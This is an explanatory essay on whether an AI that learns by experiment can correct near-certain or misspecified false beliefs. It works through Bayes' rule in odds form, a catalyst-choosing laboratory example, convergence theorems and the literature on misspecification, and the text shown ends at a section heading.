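# Whether an AI That Learns by Experiment Can Correct Its Own Mistaken Beliefs

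## The question, the two objections and the tools needed to judge them

An AI system learns by experiment when it acts, compares the outcome with what it predicted, and changes its beliefs to reduce the mismatch. A belief here is a probability that the system assigns to a statement about the world. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies such systems. In it, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The large language models behind today's chatbots instead learn first from text that people wrote, and they pick up people's mistakes along with their knowledge. Much thinking about advanced AI depends on whether an AI that starts out with mistaken beliefs can find and remove them by testing them against the world.

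Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that an AI agent connected to the world could correct the mistaken assumptions it inherits from human thought. An AI that learned to reason from the thought of 5,000 years ago, they suggest, might have explained a physical problem by the spirits living in things. One trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these stages by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles, and Silver and Sutton think an agent could do the same. Such an agent might have a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions, and it would keep correcting that model wherever the predictions failed.

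The optimistic claim, in its simplest form, is that an AI with wrong beliefs will act on them, see its predictions fail, and revise them until they are right.

The historical example supports a weaker claim than this. It is good evidence that experiment can overturn a deeply rooted error. But doing so took thousands of years and a great many people, most of whom died holding the old view, so the example gives little reason to think that any single learner must correct such an error, or correct it soon. Silver and Sutton also cite AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that began with about a hundred thousand human proofs, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof did succeed by learning from experience, but it worked in a domain where a mechanical checker accepts or rejects every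 proof, and chemistry laboratories have no such checker.

Some pessimists about AI, as well as optimists, accept a version of the claim. *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the most pessimistic organisations in the field, lists reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Yet it grants that when a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". It says the same holds for a system whose way of forming beliefs is broken, at least during training, because gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers to reduce its errors) acts on bad predictions whatever their cause.

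A stronger version concerns AI far more capable than people. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, defines an agent as efficient relative to you if it never makes a real error that you could systematically predict. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but people shouldn't expect to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could use the same reasoning they did and correct the estimate itself.

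This question concerns beliefs, but an AI can also have the wrong goals. Experiments can expose a false belief because it leads to predictions that fail. But an agent can predict everything correctly while pursuing a goal that nobody wanted it to have. MIRI argues that experience does not correct a goal in the same way when the goal fits the training cases but departs from its makers' intentions elsewhere.

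### Two objections

One objection is that a learner may begin too confident in a false belief to correct it. A single experimental result can shift a belief only by a limited amount, so a learner that is nearly certain may need more contrary results than it will ever collect. Its certainty may also give it no reason to collect them.

The other objection is that an AI correcting itself must choose the test, read the result and decide what to change using the same faculties that produced the error. If those faculties are unreliable, the correction may be unreliable too. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to a formal theory of good reasoning, describes the more general problem that an agent inside its environment must reason about itself as one more physical system, with parts that can change and can work against each other.

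### Bayes' rule in odds form

Calculating how much contrary evidence a confident learner needs to change its mind requires numbers for both its confidence and the strength of the evidence. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how beliefs should change with new evidence, supplies both.

It is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% is the same thing as odds of 4 to 1. Take two rival hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, and a piece of evidence e. Soares (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, gives the odds form:

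$$\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(e \mid H_1)}{P(e \mid H_2)} = \frac{P(H_1 \mid e)}{P(H_2 \mid e)}$$

The vertical bar means "given", so P(e | H₁) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if H₁ is true. The prior odds, on the left, are the odds the learner held before it saw e. They are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The product is the posterior odds, which the learner should hold after seeing e. This follows from the fact that the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence equals P(H) × P(e | H) / P(e). Dividing this expression for H₁ by the same expression for H₂ cancels P(e) and leaves the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

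Arbital's *Bayes' rule* works through a medical example, using prevalence figures without a citation to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose 1 blood donor in 100,000 carries HIV, and a screening test comes back positive for 99.7% of carriers and 0.2% of everybody else, a likelihood ratio of about 500. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 100,000 by this ratio gives posterior odds of 500 to 100,000, or 1 to 200, so a donor who tests positive has only about a 0.5% chance of carrying the virus. Counting people gives the same answer. Among 10 million donors, there are about 100 carriers, nearly all of whom test positive, and about 20,000 healthy donors who also test positive.

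Long strings of ratios are awkward to multiply, but logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. One bit of evidence doubles the odds. A likelihood ratio of 8 is three bits, and a ratio of one half is minus one bit. Belief can be measured in the same unit, with even odds at 0 bits and odds of 4 to 1 at +2 bits. A learner that starts at 50% and receives five independent bits in favour of a hypothesis moves to 67%, then 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The percentage steps shrink even though each bit is equally strong evidence.

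Bits also make it easier to see differences that are easy to miss in percentages. One chance in a hundred and one in a million both look like "almost nothing", but they are more than 13 bits apart. If a learner starts at −30 bits, or about one in a billion, and receives 5 bits of favourable evidence, it ends at −25 bits and, as Arbital observes, still thinks the hypothesis far less likely than the alternatives.

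A learner that gives a hypothesis zero probability will never come to believe it, whatever it sees, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis on simulated learning agents, reports that a learner that has done this to a true hypothesis is informally said to be in "Bayes Hell", and that the advice against doing it is more formally called Cromwell's rule. A learner's hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses to which it gives a probability above zero. A near-certain prior, one very close to 0 or 1 without reaching either, leaves the disfavoured hypothesis in that space, even at one in a billion, so evidence can still raise its probability.

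### The two catalysts

Suppose an AI runs a chemistry laboratory and must choose a catalyst for each run of a reaction. It knows that catalyst A succeeds in 60% of trials. It considers two hypotheses about catalyst B, that B is good and succeeds in 80% of trials, or that B is poor and succeeds in 30%. B is in fact good, but the AI gives odds of a billion to one that it is poor, perhaps because its training text repeated an old and mistaken result many times.

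Given its beliefs, the AI should use A. It expects B to succeed in just over 30% of trials, about half as often as A. Let p be the probability it gives to "B is good". Its expected success rate for B is then 0.3 + 0.5p, which exceeds A's 0.6 only when p is above 0.6, or odds of 3 to 2. The prior odds are 1 to 1,000,000,000, or about −29.9 bits. B is in fact good, so each run with A instead of B loses an average of 0.2 successes, but the AI does not know this.

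Now let it try B once. A success is more probable if B is good, and a failure is more probable if B is poor:

| Result of one trial of B | Probability if B is good | Probability if B is poor | Likelihood ratio for "B is good" | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.67 | +1.4 |
| Failure | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29 | −1.8 |

After one success, the odds on "B is good" rise from 1 in a billion to 1 in 375 million. After one failure, they fall to 1 in 3.5 billion. Both updates are correct, and after either one the AI still thinks B is a bad choice. A failure counts for somewhat more than a success, so two successes and one failure together provide only about one bit of evidence, which roughly doubles the odds. But B really does succeed four times out of five, which works in the AI's favour.

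The set-up favors the optimistic claim by giving the AI advantages that real learners never fully have: one of its two hypotheses is exactly true, it knows exactly what each one predicts, it reads its instruments without error, and it applies Bayes' rule without mistakes.

### What "converging to the truth" can mean

The claim that a learner will converge to correct beliefs can mean three things, which people often don't distinguish in everyday talk. The probability the learner gives to the true hypothesis may approach 1, it may come to predict well the data it actually observes, or it may come to predict well what would follow from actions it does not take. A learner that settles on a true and complete hypothesis does all three, since such a hypothesis determines what every action would bring about. But a learner can predict its own observations perfectly while it remains wrong about the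 hypothesis and about the actions it leaves untried.

Suppose the AI in the laboratory uses catalyst A a thousand times. It predicts success in 60% of runs, and about 60% succeed, so nothing surprises it. Its belief about B doesn't change, because a success with A is equally probable whether B is good or poor. The likelihood ratio is 1, so each run supplies zero bits of evidence about B, and the odds are still a billion to one after the thousandth run. The AI would still predict a 30% success rate for B, when the true rate is 80%.

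Reinforcement-learning theory has a name for the part that goes well. A policy is a rule that tells an agent what to do after any given history, and the value of a policy is the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less, that the agent can expect from following it. *On-policy value convergence* means that the agent's estimate of the value of the policy it follows approaches the true value. In the notation of Leike's *Exploration Potential* (2016),

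$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} - \hat{V}^{\pi}_{t} \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where π is the policy, μ the true environment, V the true value and V̂ the agent's estimate at time t. A Bayesian learner has this property if the true environment is among those it considers. Leike adds at once that the property does not imply that the agent's model of the environment converges to the truth, or that the agent learns the value of any other policy. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, explains why: an agent that underrates some other policy may not follow it, and so may never learn that its real value is much higher.

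An AI can try every action and still be unable to tell some hypotheses apart. Aslanides mentions the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Until then, it makes the same predictions as the ordinary view, so no observation can distinguish the two. Likewise, the laboratory AI could test catalyst B until it knew today's success rate to three decimal places without learning anything about whether B will stop working next week. It would be right about what each catalyst would do now, but its belief about whether B will keep working would rest entirely on its prior.

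Whether A is a better choice than B depends on what both would do, including the one the AI doesn't choose. An AI that always predicts its own results correctly may therefore still be choosing badly. The optimistic claim relies on failed predictions to trigger correction, and in this case there are none.

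## How much evidence it takes to undo a near-certain false belief

Suppose the laboratory's staff show the AI one trial of catalyst B after another, so that it has no say in whether anyone tests B. B is in fact good, so four trials in five succeed, and the average evidence for the truth per trial is

$$0.8 \log_2 \frac{0.8}{0.3} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 0.77 \text{ bits.}$$

Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the false hypothesis from the true one. It measures how quickly evidence against one hypothesis builds up when the other is true. The AI's prior of one in a billion is equivalent to 29.9 bits of evidence against the truth, and 29.9 divided by 0.77 is 38.8, so about 39 trials should bring it to even odds. One more trial brings the odds to 3 to 2, where the AI starts to prefer B to A. After about 78 trials, it is as sure that B is good as it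 once was that B was poor.

These figures are averages, and luck matters a lot with so few trials. In 39 trials, the AI needs at least 32 successes to pass even odds, and it has a 47% chance of getting them. In 60 trials, it needs at least 43 and has a 96% chance.

This AI can therefore recover from a nearly certain false belief, and the objection that it cannot is wrong if taken literally. The number of trials it needs grows only with the logarithm of its initial odds against the truth. If it gives the truth a prior of one in a billion billion, it needs 78 trials to reach even odds, and with a prior of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ it needs about 430. A million trials would be too few only if the prior were below roughly 1 in 10 to the power 232,000.

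The AI could reach a number like that if it made the ordinary mistake of counting each copy of the old result about B in its training text as a separate bit of evidence. Thirty copies would be enough to make it a billion to one sure, and a million copies would take 1.3 million trials to undo.

The number of trials needed also depends on how much the two hypotheses' predictions differ. If the choice had been between a B that succeeds in 62% of trials and one that succeeds in 58%, each trial would supply less than a two-hundredth of a bit of evidence, and the AI would need about 6,250 trials. The error would do little harm in the meantime, since using A at 60% would lose only one success in fifty runs. A mistaken belief about a rare disaster is worse. Suppose B wrecks the reactor once in 10,000 runs, and the AI is a billion to one sure that the figure is once in a million. It would need about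 57,000 runs to reach even odds, and would wreck five or six reactors in that time.

However, a prior of exactly zero stays at zero, whether after 39 trials or 39 million. The British statistician Dennis Lindley named the advice to avoid such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken. Lindley advised keeping a little probability even for the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, since otherwise you wouldn't believe it even if astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

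### What the convergence theorems promise

The catalyst calculation is an instance of a much more general result, which the mathematician Joseph Doob established in 1949. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, gives a full proof. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging chance process. It also assumes that the hypotheses are identifiable, which means that any two of them assign different probabilities to at least one possible result. Write Θ for the set of hypotheses and Π for the learner's prior. Then there is a set Θ₁ of hypotheses, with Π(Θ₁) = 1, such that if the true hypothesis θ₁ is in Θ₁,

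$$P(\theta \in B \mid X_1, \ldots, X_n) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

for every neighbourhood B of θ₁, however small, and for almost every stream of data X₁, X₂, … that θ₁ produces. This is convergence to the truth about a hypothesis, which is the most ambitious kind.

The proof has two main steps. First, a Bayesian learner's probability for a hypothesis almost surely converges to a limit. The learner cannot expect this probability to rise, because if it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it would already have reason to be more confident today. This makes the probability a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 almost surely converges. Second, the limit is the right one, because an endless record reveals the exact long-run frequency of every result, and if the hypotheses are identifiable, those frequencies fit only one of them.

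The theorem's guarantee applies to the laboratory AI even if B is good. The AI gives "B is good" a probability of one in a billion, so any set of hypotheses with prior probability 1 must include that hypothesis. Without it, the total would fall short of 1 by a billionth. If the AI instead gave "B is good" a prior of zero, the set containing only "B is poor" would have probability 1. The theorem would still hold, but it would guarantee nothing if B is good.

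That gap has drawn much criticism. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of a learner who puts all its probability on a single number. Every other number belongs to a set of prior probability zero, so the theorem holds trivially even though the learner never learns anything. Miller thinks this misses the point, because a sensible prior does far better. If a finite list of numbers describes each hypothesis, and the prior gives some probability to every region of possible values, the exceptions take up zero volume. Yet he grants that the theorem cannot be used to determine whether a particular hypothesis is among them, which *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) calls a major drawback. The theorem also does not show how long convergence takes, and the figure of 39 trials came from the likelihood ratios.

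Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) reviews several results about which priors lead to the truth, proved by the statistician David Freedman in the 1960s. When each trial has finitely many possible outcomes, a prior leads to the truth exactly when it gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. A trial of B can only succeed or fail, so the AI is safe here. It would be less safe if each trial could yield any of infinitely many products and it had to learn the chance of each. Freedman showed that for any two hypotheses about such a process, there is a prior that leaves the first open but makes the learner become certain of the second when the first is true. Priors that always succeed exist for these problems, but they are unusual in one mathematical sense.

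The other classic theorem, published by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962, gives a condition under which two learners who see the same data will come to agree. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains it. Let P and Q be the probabilities that the two learners assign to whole streams of future observations. Suppose P dominates Q, meaning that Q gives zero probability to anything P gives zero probability. After n observations, let dₙ be the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event. Then dₙ goes to zero with probability one according to Q. So if Q describes how the world really works, learner P comes to predict its data as well as anyone could.

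QuantEcon simulates two learners watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. At the start, the sceptic expects heads on 11% of flips and the optimist on 89%. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip are only about one percentage point apart, but their forecasts of the whole future still differ by 0.23, down from 0.99 at the start. According to the lecture, the theorem does not cover this simulation. Each learner spreads its belief over every possible bias and so gives zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%, which violates the theorem's domination condition. The forecasts do merge, but proving this requires a different theorem.

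Domination can also fail in cases where no other theorem helps. Two learners may agree that every finite record is possible, while one is certain that the endless record has some feature and the other is certain that it doesn't. In that case dₙ can stay at 1 forever. When the theorem does apply, it guarantees agreement only about the data the learners see, so they can still disagree about what lies behind the data if the reliability of an instrument is in doubt.

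### Certainty by the learner's own reckoning

Both theorems contain the phrase "with probability one", and in Doob's the probability is the learner's own. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, shows why this matters with the example of two people watching a coin. One is sure that it is fair, so she gives probability one to the frequency of heads settling at a half. The other is sure that it lands heads a third of the time, so he gives that same event probability zero. Both are certain that the data will turn out as they should, but they expect incompatible results. According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), Doob's result may be enough for a Bayesian, but a frequentist will ask for more, because they want a method to work whatever the truth is.

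In "Bayesian Orgulity" ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot argues that the learner's certainty is a vice. Suppose the laboratory AI wants to know whether B will at some point begin to succeed in every trial. Any finite record is compatible with either answer, because failures may keep recurring after any number of successes, and a permanent run of successes may begin after any number of failures. Belot calls a prior open-minded about such a question if, whatever the AI has seen so far, some further results would push its probability of a "yes" above one half and others would push it below.

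An opponent who picks the results could show successes until the AI thinks it more likely than not that the failures have ended, then show failures until it changes its mind, and keep alternating this way forever. Open-mindedness guarantees that each reversal is possible, so there is always some record on which the AI never settles. Belot also proves that the records on which it does settle form a negligible set in the sense used in topology, the branch of mathematics concerned with nearness and limits.

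The AI must nevertheless assign a total probability of zero to the records on which it fails. Belot concedes that every other open-minded method also fails on typical records, but he objects that Bayesians are forbidden to admit that theirs does. He imagines choosing a prior, finding it well suited to the problem, and still thinking that it might fail, which is incoherent under Bayesian theory.

An older defence, which Zaffora Blando takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is that a Bayesian can't sensibly ask why the truth should lie outside the set of probability zero. The probability is the learner's degree of belief, so the learner already believes that the truth lies outside it. This seems right as an account of coherence, but it gives nobody else a reason to think the learner's beliefs are any good.

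Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that the worry largely goes away once convergence means learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, gives a different reply, using a version of probability theory that includes infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. This lets a learner distinguish infinite hypotheses that finite evidence can approximate from those that it cannot. The claim that B's long-run success rate is one half is plausibly of the first kind, while a claim about the "last" result in an infinitely long record is of the second. The ordinary convergence theorem still holds, but a learner can give a non-negligible probability to never learning whether a claim of the second kind is true.

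These replies remove most of the worry for a laboratory AI. Whether B succeeds 80% or 30% of the time is a question about frequencies, like the bias of a coin, which Belot lists among the problems that typical Bayesian learners solve whichever answer is true. His argument does remove one possible reason for trusting an AI, which is its certainty that it will converge. That certainty follows mathematically from having any prior, so a learner with a terrible prior has it too.

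Other replies allow for modesty by weakening the rules of probability. The philosopher Adam Elga proposed dropping countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an endless list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities. Without this rule, a learner can coherently give a positive probability to its own failure. In *Deceptive Credences* (2021), Gong, Kadane and colleagues reply that such a learner may be no more modest in practice. They call a stream of data deceptive for a hypothesis if the learner's probability for that hypothesis converges to 1 when it is false, or to 0 when it is true.

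In one example, Gong and colleagues consider a chaotic success rate, one that never settles and keeps returning close to 0% and close to 100%. The learner's prior is a mixture of two parts. One part gives such chaos probability zero. The other is certain of chaos, but it is also certain of one particular sequence of results. If each part has half the weight, the learner begins at 50% for chaos. As soon as one result departs from that sequence, the second part is ruled out, and the probability of chaos falls to zero and stays there. If the results really are chaotic, the learner has gone from an even chance to complete confidence in a falsehood. It had given a probability of one half to being deceived in this way, but Gong and colleagues point out that this does not help, because the learner makes the same decisions as one that has reached the truth and cannot tell from its experience which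 of the two it is.

These cases are contrived, and no laboratory needs to worry about that one in particular. But a small doubt about its instruments is enough to keep a learner confident of a falsehood, even when it sees endless data in favour of the truth.

### When the near-certain belief concerns the evidence

In the 39-trial calculation the AI never doubted its instruments, although it would be unusual to trust a laboratory detector to within one part in a billion. Suppose B might give off a by-product that the detector mistakes for the product that the reaction is meant to make. Every such reading would count as a success. The AI thinks this improbable and gives it one chance in a thousand, which leaves three hypotheses to compare:

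| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Rate of success that the instrument will report |
|---|---|---|
| B is poor and the instrument is sound | about 0.999 | 30% |
| B is poor and the instrument wrongly reports 80% success | 0.001 | 80% |
| B is good | 0.000000001 | 80% |

The instrument reports success in about 80% of trials. After roughly 13 trials, the AI thinks the instrument is as likely to be faulty as not. By the 39th, where it previously reached even odds on B, it is almost certain that the instrument is faulty. The odds of "B is good" against "B is poor and the instrument is sound" have risen exactly as before. But the odds of "B is good" against the faulty-instrument hypothesis have not changed, because the two predict the same readings and every trial has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. A faulty instrument therefore remains a million times likelier than a good catalyst, however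 many trials the AI runs.

The probability that B is good therefore has a ceiling. If g is its prior probability, and f is the prior probability that B is poor but the evidence would look this way regardless, then no number of trials can lift it above

$$\frac{g}{g + f}.$$

Here the AI's belief rises a thousandfold, or 10 bits, and stops at one in a million, which is 20 bits short of even odds.

An AI that is nearly certain of a false belief can reason correctly and still dismiss contrary results as measurement errors. A chemist whose thermometer showed water boiling at 40 °C in an ordinary kitchen would rightly conclude that the thermometer was faulty. The AI makes the same inference from a false belief, so careful reasoning alone won't correct the belief.

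The convergence theorems don't help either. Doob's theorem requires identifiable hypotheses, meaning ones that enough data could tell apart, and these two are not. Belot compares this to tossing a coin, which can reveal its bias but not whether it is a nickel or a dime. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does apply, but it guarantees agreement only about data. The AI and a colleague who trusts the detector will both predict that it will report success on 80% of future trials, but the AI will keep using A.

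More trials with the same instrument no longer help the AI, but trials with a different kind of instrument do. Suppose a second instrument, which works on another principle, reads a new batch of trials. It too has one chance in a thousand of wrongly reporting 80% success, and its faults are independent of the first one's. If it also reports 80%, B can be poor only if both instruments are faulty, which had a prior probability of one in a million. Each additional independent instrument makes that probability a thousand times smaller. The next table gives the ceiling on the AI's probability that B is good when all the instruments report 80%, however long the batches. Its last column adds one chance in a million of a shared fault that would make every instrument wrongly report 80%.

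| Instruments | Ceiling if all faults are independent | Ceiling with a one-in-a-million shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If the instruments' faults are independent, three instruments bring the AI to even odds that B is good, and a fourth convinces it. When the AI allows for a shared fault, the probability it gives to B's being good never exceeds one in a thousand, however many instruments are added. It can reach even odds only if it thinks a shared fault is no likelier than B's being good, which it puts at one in a billion. Shared faults can easily arise. The staff may have calibrated every instrument with the same mislabelled sample, or one program may process all the readings.

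The AI can also test the detector itself, if the suspected fault would show up when measuring something other than B. For example, if the AI suspects that the detector reports 80% success for anything, it can run A through it, and about 132 trials reporting A's familiar 60% will cancel the million-to-one odds. This test would not help with the by-product, because only B gives it off.

The example assumes that the fault produces exactly the 80% success rate that a good catalyst would. Suppose instead that a faulty instrument could report any success rate from 0 to 100% with equal probability. An observed rate of 80% then favours "B is good", because that hypothesis predicts 80% specifically and the fault hypothesis does not. But the likelihood ratio in its favour grows only roughly as the square root of the number of trials, so cancelling odds of a million to one against it takes about a trillion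 trials. If the AI is also a little unsure of the exact rate at which a good catalyst succeeds, the ratio eventually stops growing.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz studied this last situation in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016). In their model, two observers watch the same endless stream of signals, and each is slightly unsure how often a given signal appears under each state of the world. They can learn only the long-run frequency of the signals from the stream. Each must then judge how probable that frequency was under each state, and their judgments may differ, leaving them in permanent disagreement. This disagreement need not shrink as their uncertainty about the signals shrinks towards zero. Whether it does depends on how much probability they assign to frequencies far from the expected one. A tiny uncertainty does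 little harm if that probability falls off as fast as the tails of a bell curve, but can leave a large and permanent disagreement if it falls off slowly.

The same evidence can move two people's opinions further apart, as the physicist E. T. Jaynes pointed out in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003). Suppose the maker of catalyst B publishes ten favourable reports. One reader thinks each report is twice as likely to appear if B is good as if it is poor. Another thinks companies advertise most heavily the products they can't otherwise sell, so each report is twice as likely if B is poor. Both start at even odds and apply Bayes' rule. After ten reports, the first reader gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that B is good, and the second gives the same odds that it is poor. Jaynes also considered experiments that seemed to show telepathy. He already thought error or deception by the experimenters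 was much more likely than telepathy, so more impressive results made him more confident that something was wrong with the experiments.

In all these cases the learner records its data accurately, and its false belief affects only how it interprets them. In *Trapped Priors as a Basic Problem of Rationality* (2021), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a worse problem, in which the belief distorts the data too. He argued that what people experience is a blend of raw sensation and expectation. Someone with a severe fear of dogs may therefore find meeting a calm, friendly dog frightening, and the experience feels like further evidence that dogs are dangerous. The learner then treats this evidence as independent of the prior that shaped it.

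An AI that keeps its own laboratory notes could make the same mistake. Suppose it is so sure B is poor that it strikes out some of B's successes as probable contamination, keeps all the failures, and then updates on the remaining trials as if they were the complete record. If it strikes out more than about 68% of the successes, the remaining trials will, on average, support the false belief. Its confidence that B is poor then grows with every batch, whether it runs 39 trials or 39,000. Unlike the doubt about the detector, this error violates Bayes' rule. A familiar remedy is to have someone who does not know which catalyst went into the reactor decide which trials to keep.

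## When the truth is not among the hypotheses considered

The laboratory AI could recover from odds of a billion to one against the truth because it gave the truth a nonzero probability. Suppose instead that every report in its training text puts catalyst B's success rate at either 30% or 50%. The AI gives each of these rates a probability of one half and every other rate zero. B actually succeeds in 80% of trials, so the true rate is not among the AI's hypotheses. Statisticians call this misspecification.

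Unlike a near-certain prior, a missing hypothesis is beyond the reach of any number of trials. The AI still learns from each trial, but only which of its two wrong hypotheses fits better. On average, a trial supplies

$$0.8 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.3} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.7} \approx 0.49 \text{ bits}$$

in favour of 50%. After 20 trials, the AI typically favours 50% over 30% by about 900 to 1, and after 100 trials by hundreds of trillions to one.

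None of this improves its choice of catalyst. Under both hypotheses, B's success rate is below A's 60%, so the AI prefers A from the start and no result can change that. Its expected success rate for B rises from 40% to 50% and stays there, while the AI grows ever more certain of that wrong figure.

### The closest hypothesis available

The statistician Robert Berk worked out where such a learner ends up. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a particular set of hypotheses, even if all of them are false. For independent trials like these, the set contains the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy, which is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P₀ gives the true probability of each result x, and P_θ gives its probability under hypothesis θ, the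 divergence is

$$D(P_0 \,\|\, P_\theta) = \sum_x P_0(x) \log_2 \frac{P_0(x)}{P_\theta(x)},$$

and the posterior gathers around whichever θ makes it smallest.

The case of two hypotheses shows why. Over many trials, the average evidence per trial for θ₁ over θ₂ approaches D(P₀‖P_θ₂) − D(P₀‖P_θ₁). Unless the difference is zero, the odds grow without limit in favour of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved a similar result for hypothesis spaces too rich to describe with a finite list of numbers.

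The next table gives the divergence for four hypotheses about B, along with the catalyst that an AI convinced of each one would use.

| Success rate the hypothesis gives B | Divergence from the true 80%, in bits per trial | Catalyst the AI would use |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.77 | A |
| 50% | 0.28 | A |
| 70% | 0.04 | B |
| 99% | 0.62 | B |

The gap between the first two rows is the 0.49 bits per trial calculated above. The third row shows that misspecification can be harmless. An AI that considered only 30% and 70% would settle on 70%, which is false but leads it to the right catalyst. Engineers still build bridges with Newton's mechanics, which is also false but accurate enough for that purpose.

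In the last row, an AI that considers only 50% and 99% settles on 50% and uses A, although 99% is numerically closer to the true rate of 80% and would have led it to use B. Failures are so improbable under the 99% hypothesis that each one counts against it by 5.6 bits, while each success counts in its favour by only about one. Relative entropy measures how well a hypothesis predicts the data, and when all the hypotheses are wrong, the one that predicts best may not lead to the best action.

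### When updating makes the forecasts worse

Two hypotheses can also be equally close to the truth, and Berk found that the posterior may then never settle. Suppose catalyst B succeeds in exactly half of its trials, and the AI considers only success rates of 30% and 70%, starting at even odds. Each success adds 1.2 bits in favour of 70%, and each failure removes the same amount. Successes and failures are equally probable, so the AI's log-odds follow a random walk, which tends to move further from zero over time but keeps returning. After 10,000 trials, there is about a 96% chance that the AI is more than 99% sure of one of the two hypotheses, although both are false. Over a long enough run, it will switch between them repeatedly.

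Yet learning from the data made the AI's predictions worse. It began with even odds on success rates of 30% and 70% for B, so its expected success rate was 50%, which is exactly right.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi built an example of this kind in a blog post, *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009). Each observation comes, with equal chance, from one of two bell curves, centred at −1 and +1 and each with a standard deviation of 1. The learner considers only the hypotheses that all the data come from the left-hand curve and that all of them come from the right-hand one. It too starts at even odds with a perfect forecast. If z is the sum of the observations so far, its posterior probability for the right-hand curve is

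$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2z}}.$$

The sum z follows a random walk, and after n observations its typical distance from zero is about √(2n). After 100 observations, that distance is enough for the learner to favor one curve over the other by about a trillion to one.

In both examples, the best available forecast is a mixture of two hypotheses, but Bayes' rule does not preserve the mixture because it assumes that exactly one hypothesis is true. A learner that expects all its models to be wrong may do better to keep several and average their predictions. Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) discusses the advantages of doing so and gives conditions under which the posterior converges when every hypothesis is false and the observations depend on one another.

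A wrong posterior can also be steady. In the blog post's second example, the data come from the same two curves, but the learner assumes a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and tries to learn its centre. It becomes certain that the centre is zero, which matches the mean of the data, but their variance is 2, not the assumed 1. Observations more than three units from zero occur about eight times as often as the learner expects, and it never adjusts because none of its hypotheses allows for a wider spread.

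### Failure without excluding anything

Freedman's priors show that the obvious precaution of excluding no hypothesis may not be enough in an infinite hypothesis space. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) shows that priors suggested by practising statisticians can fail too, which answers Bayesians who might object that nobody would use priors like Freedman's.

In one case, the learner measures a fixed quantity, such as the boiling point of a solvent, with an instrument whose errors are symmetric around zero but otherwise unknown. It spreads its belief over infinitely many possible error distributions, centred on the Cauchy curve, which resembles a bell curve with much heavier tails. The true errors cluster around three values, most densely at zero. For some errors of this kind, even a large number of readings leaves the learner's estimate close to one of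 two wrong values, the same fixed distance above or below the truth, with about an even chance of each. The plain average of the readings would have converged on the true value.

The cause is close to misspecification. Although the learner allowed for other error distributions, its estimate for these errors ends up almost where it would have been if it had assumed a Cauchy distribution. Two wrong values then fit equally well, one on each side of the truth.

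Diaconis and Freedman also report that the same estimate is right whenever the true errors have a single clear peak. They add that when the task is to learn the probabilities of infinitely many possible outcomes, statisticians can approximate any prior as closely as they like with one that converges to the truth, whatever it is. So people who understand a problem well can often find a safe prior for it, but an AI that meets a new problem would have to find one for itself.

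### Considering every computable hypothesis

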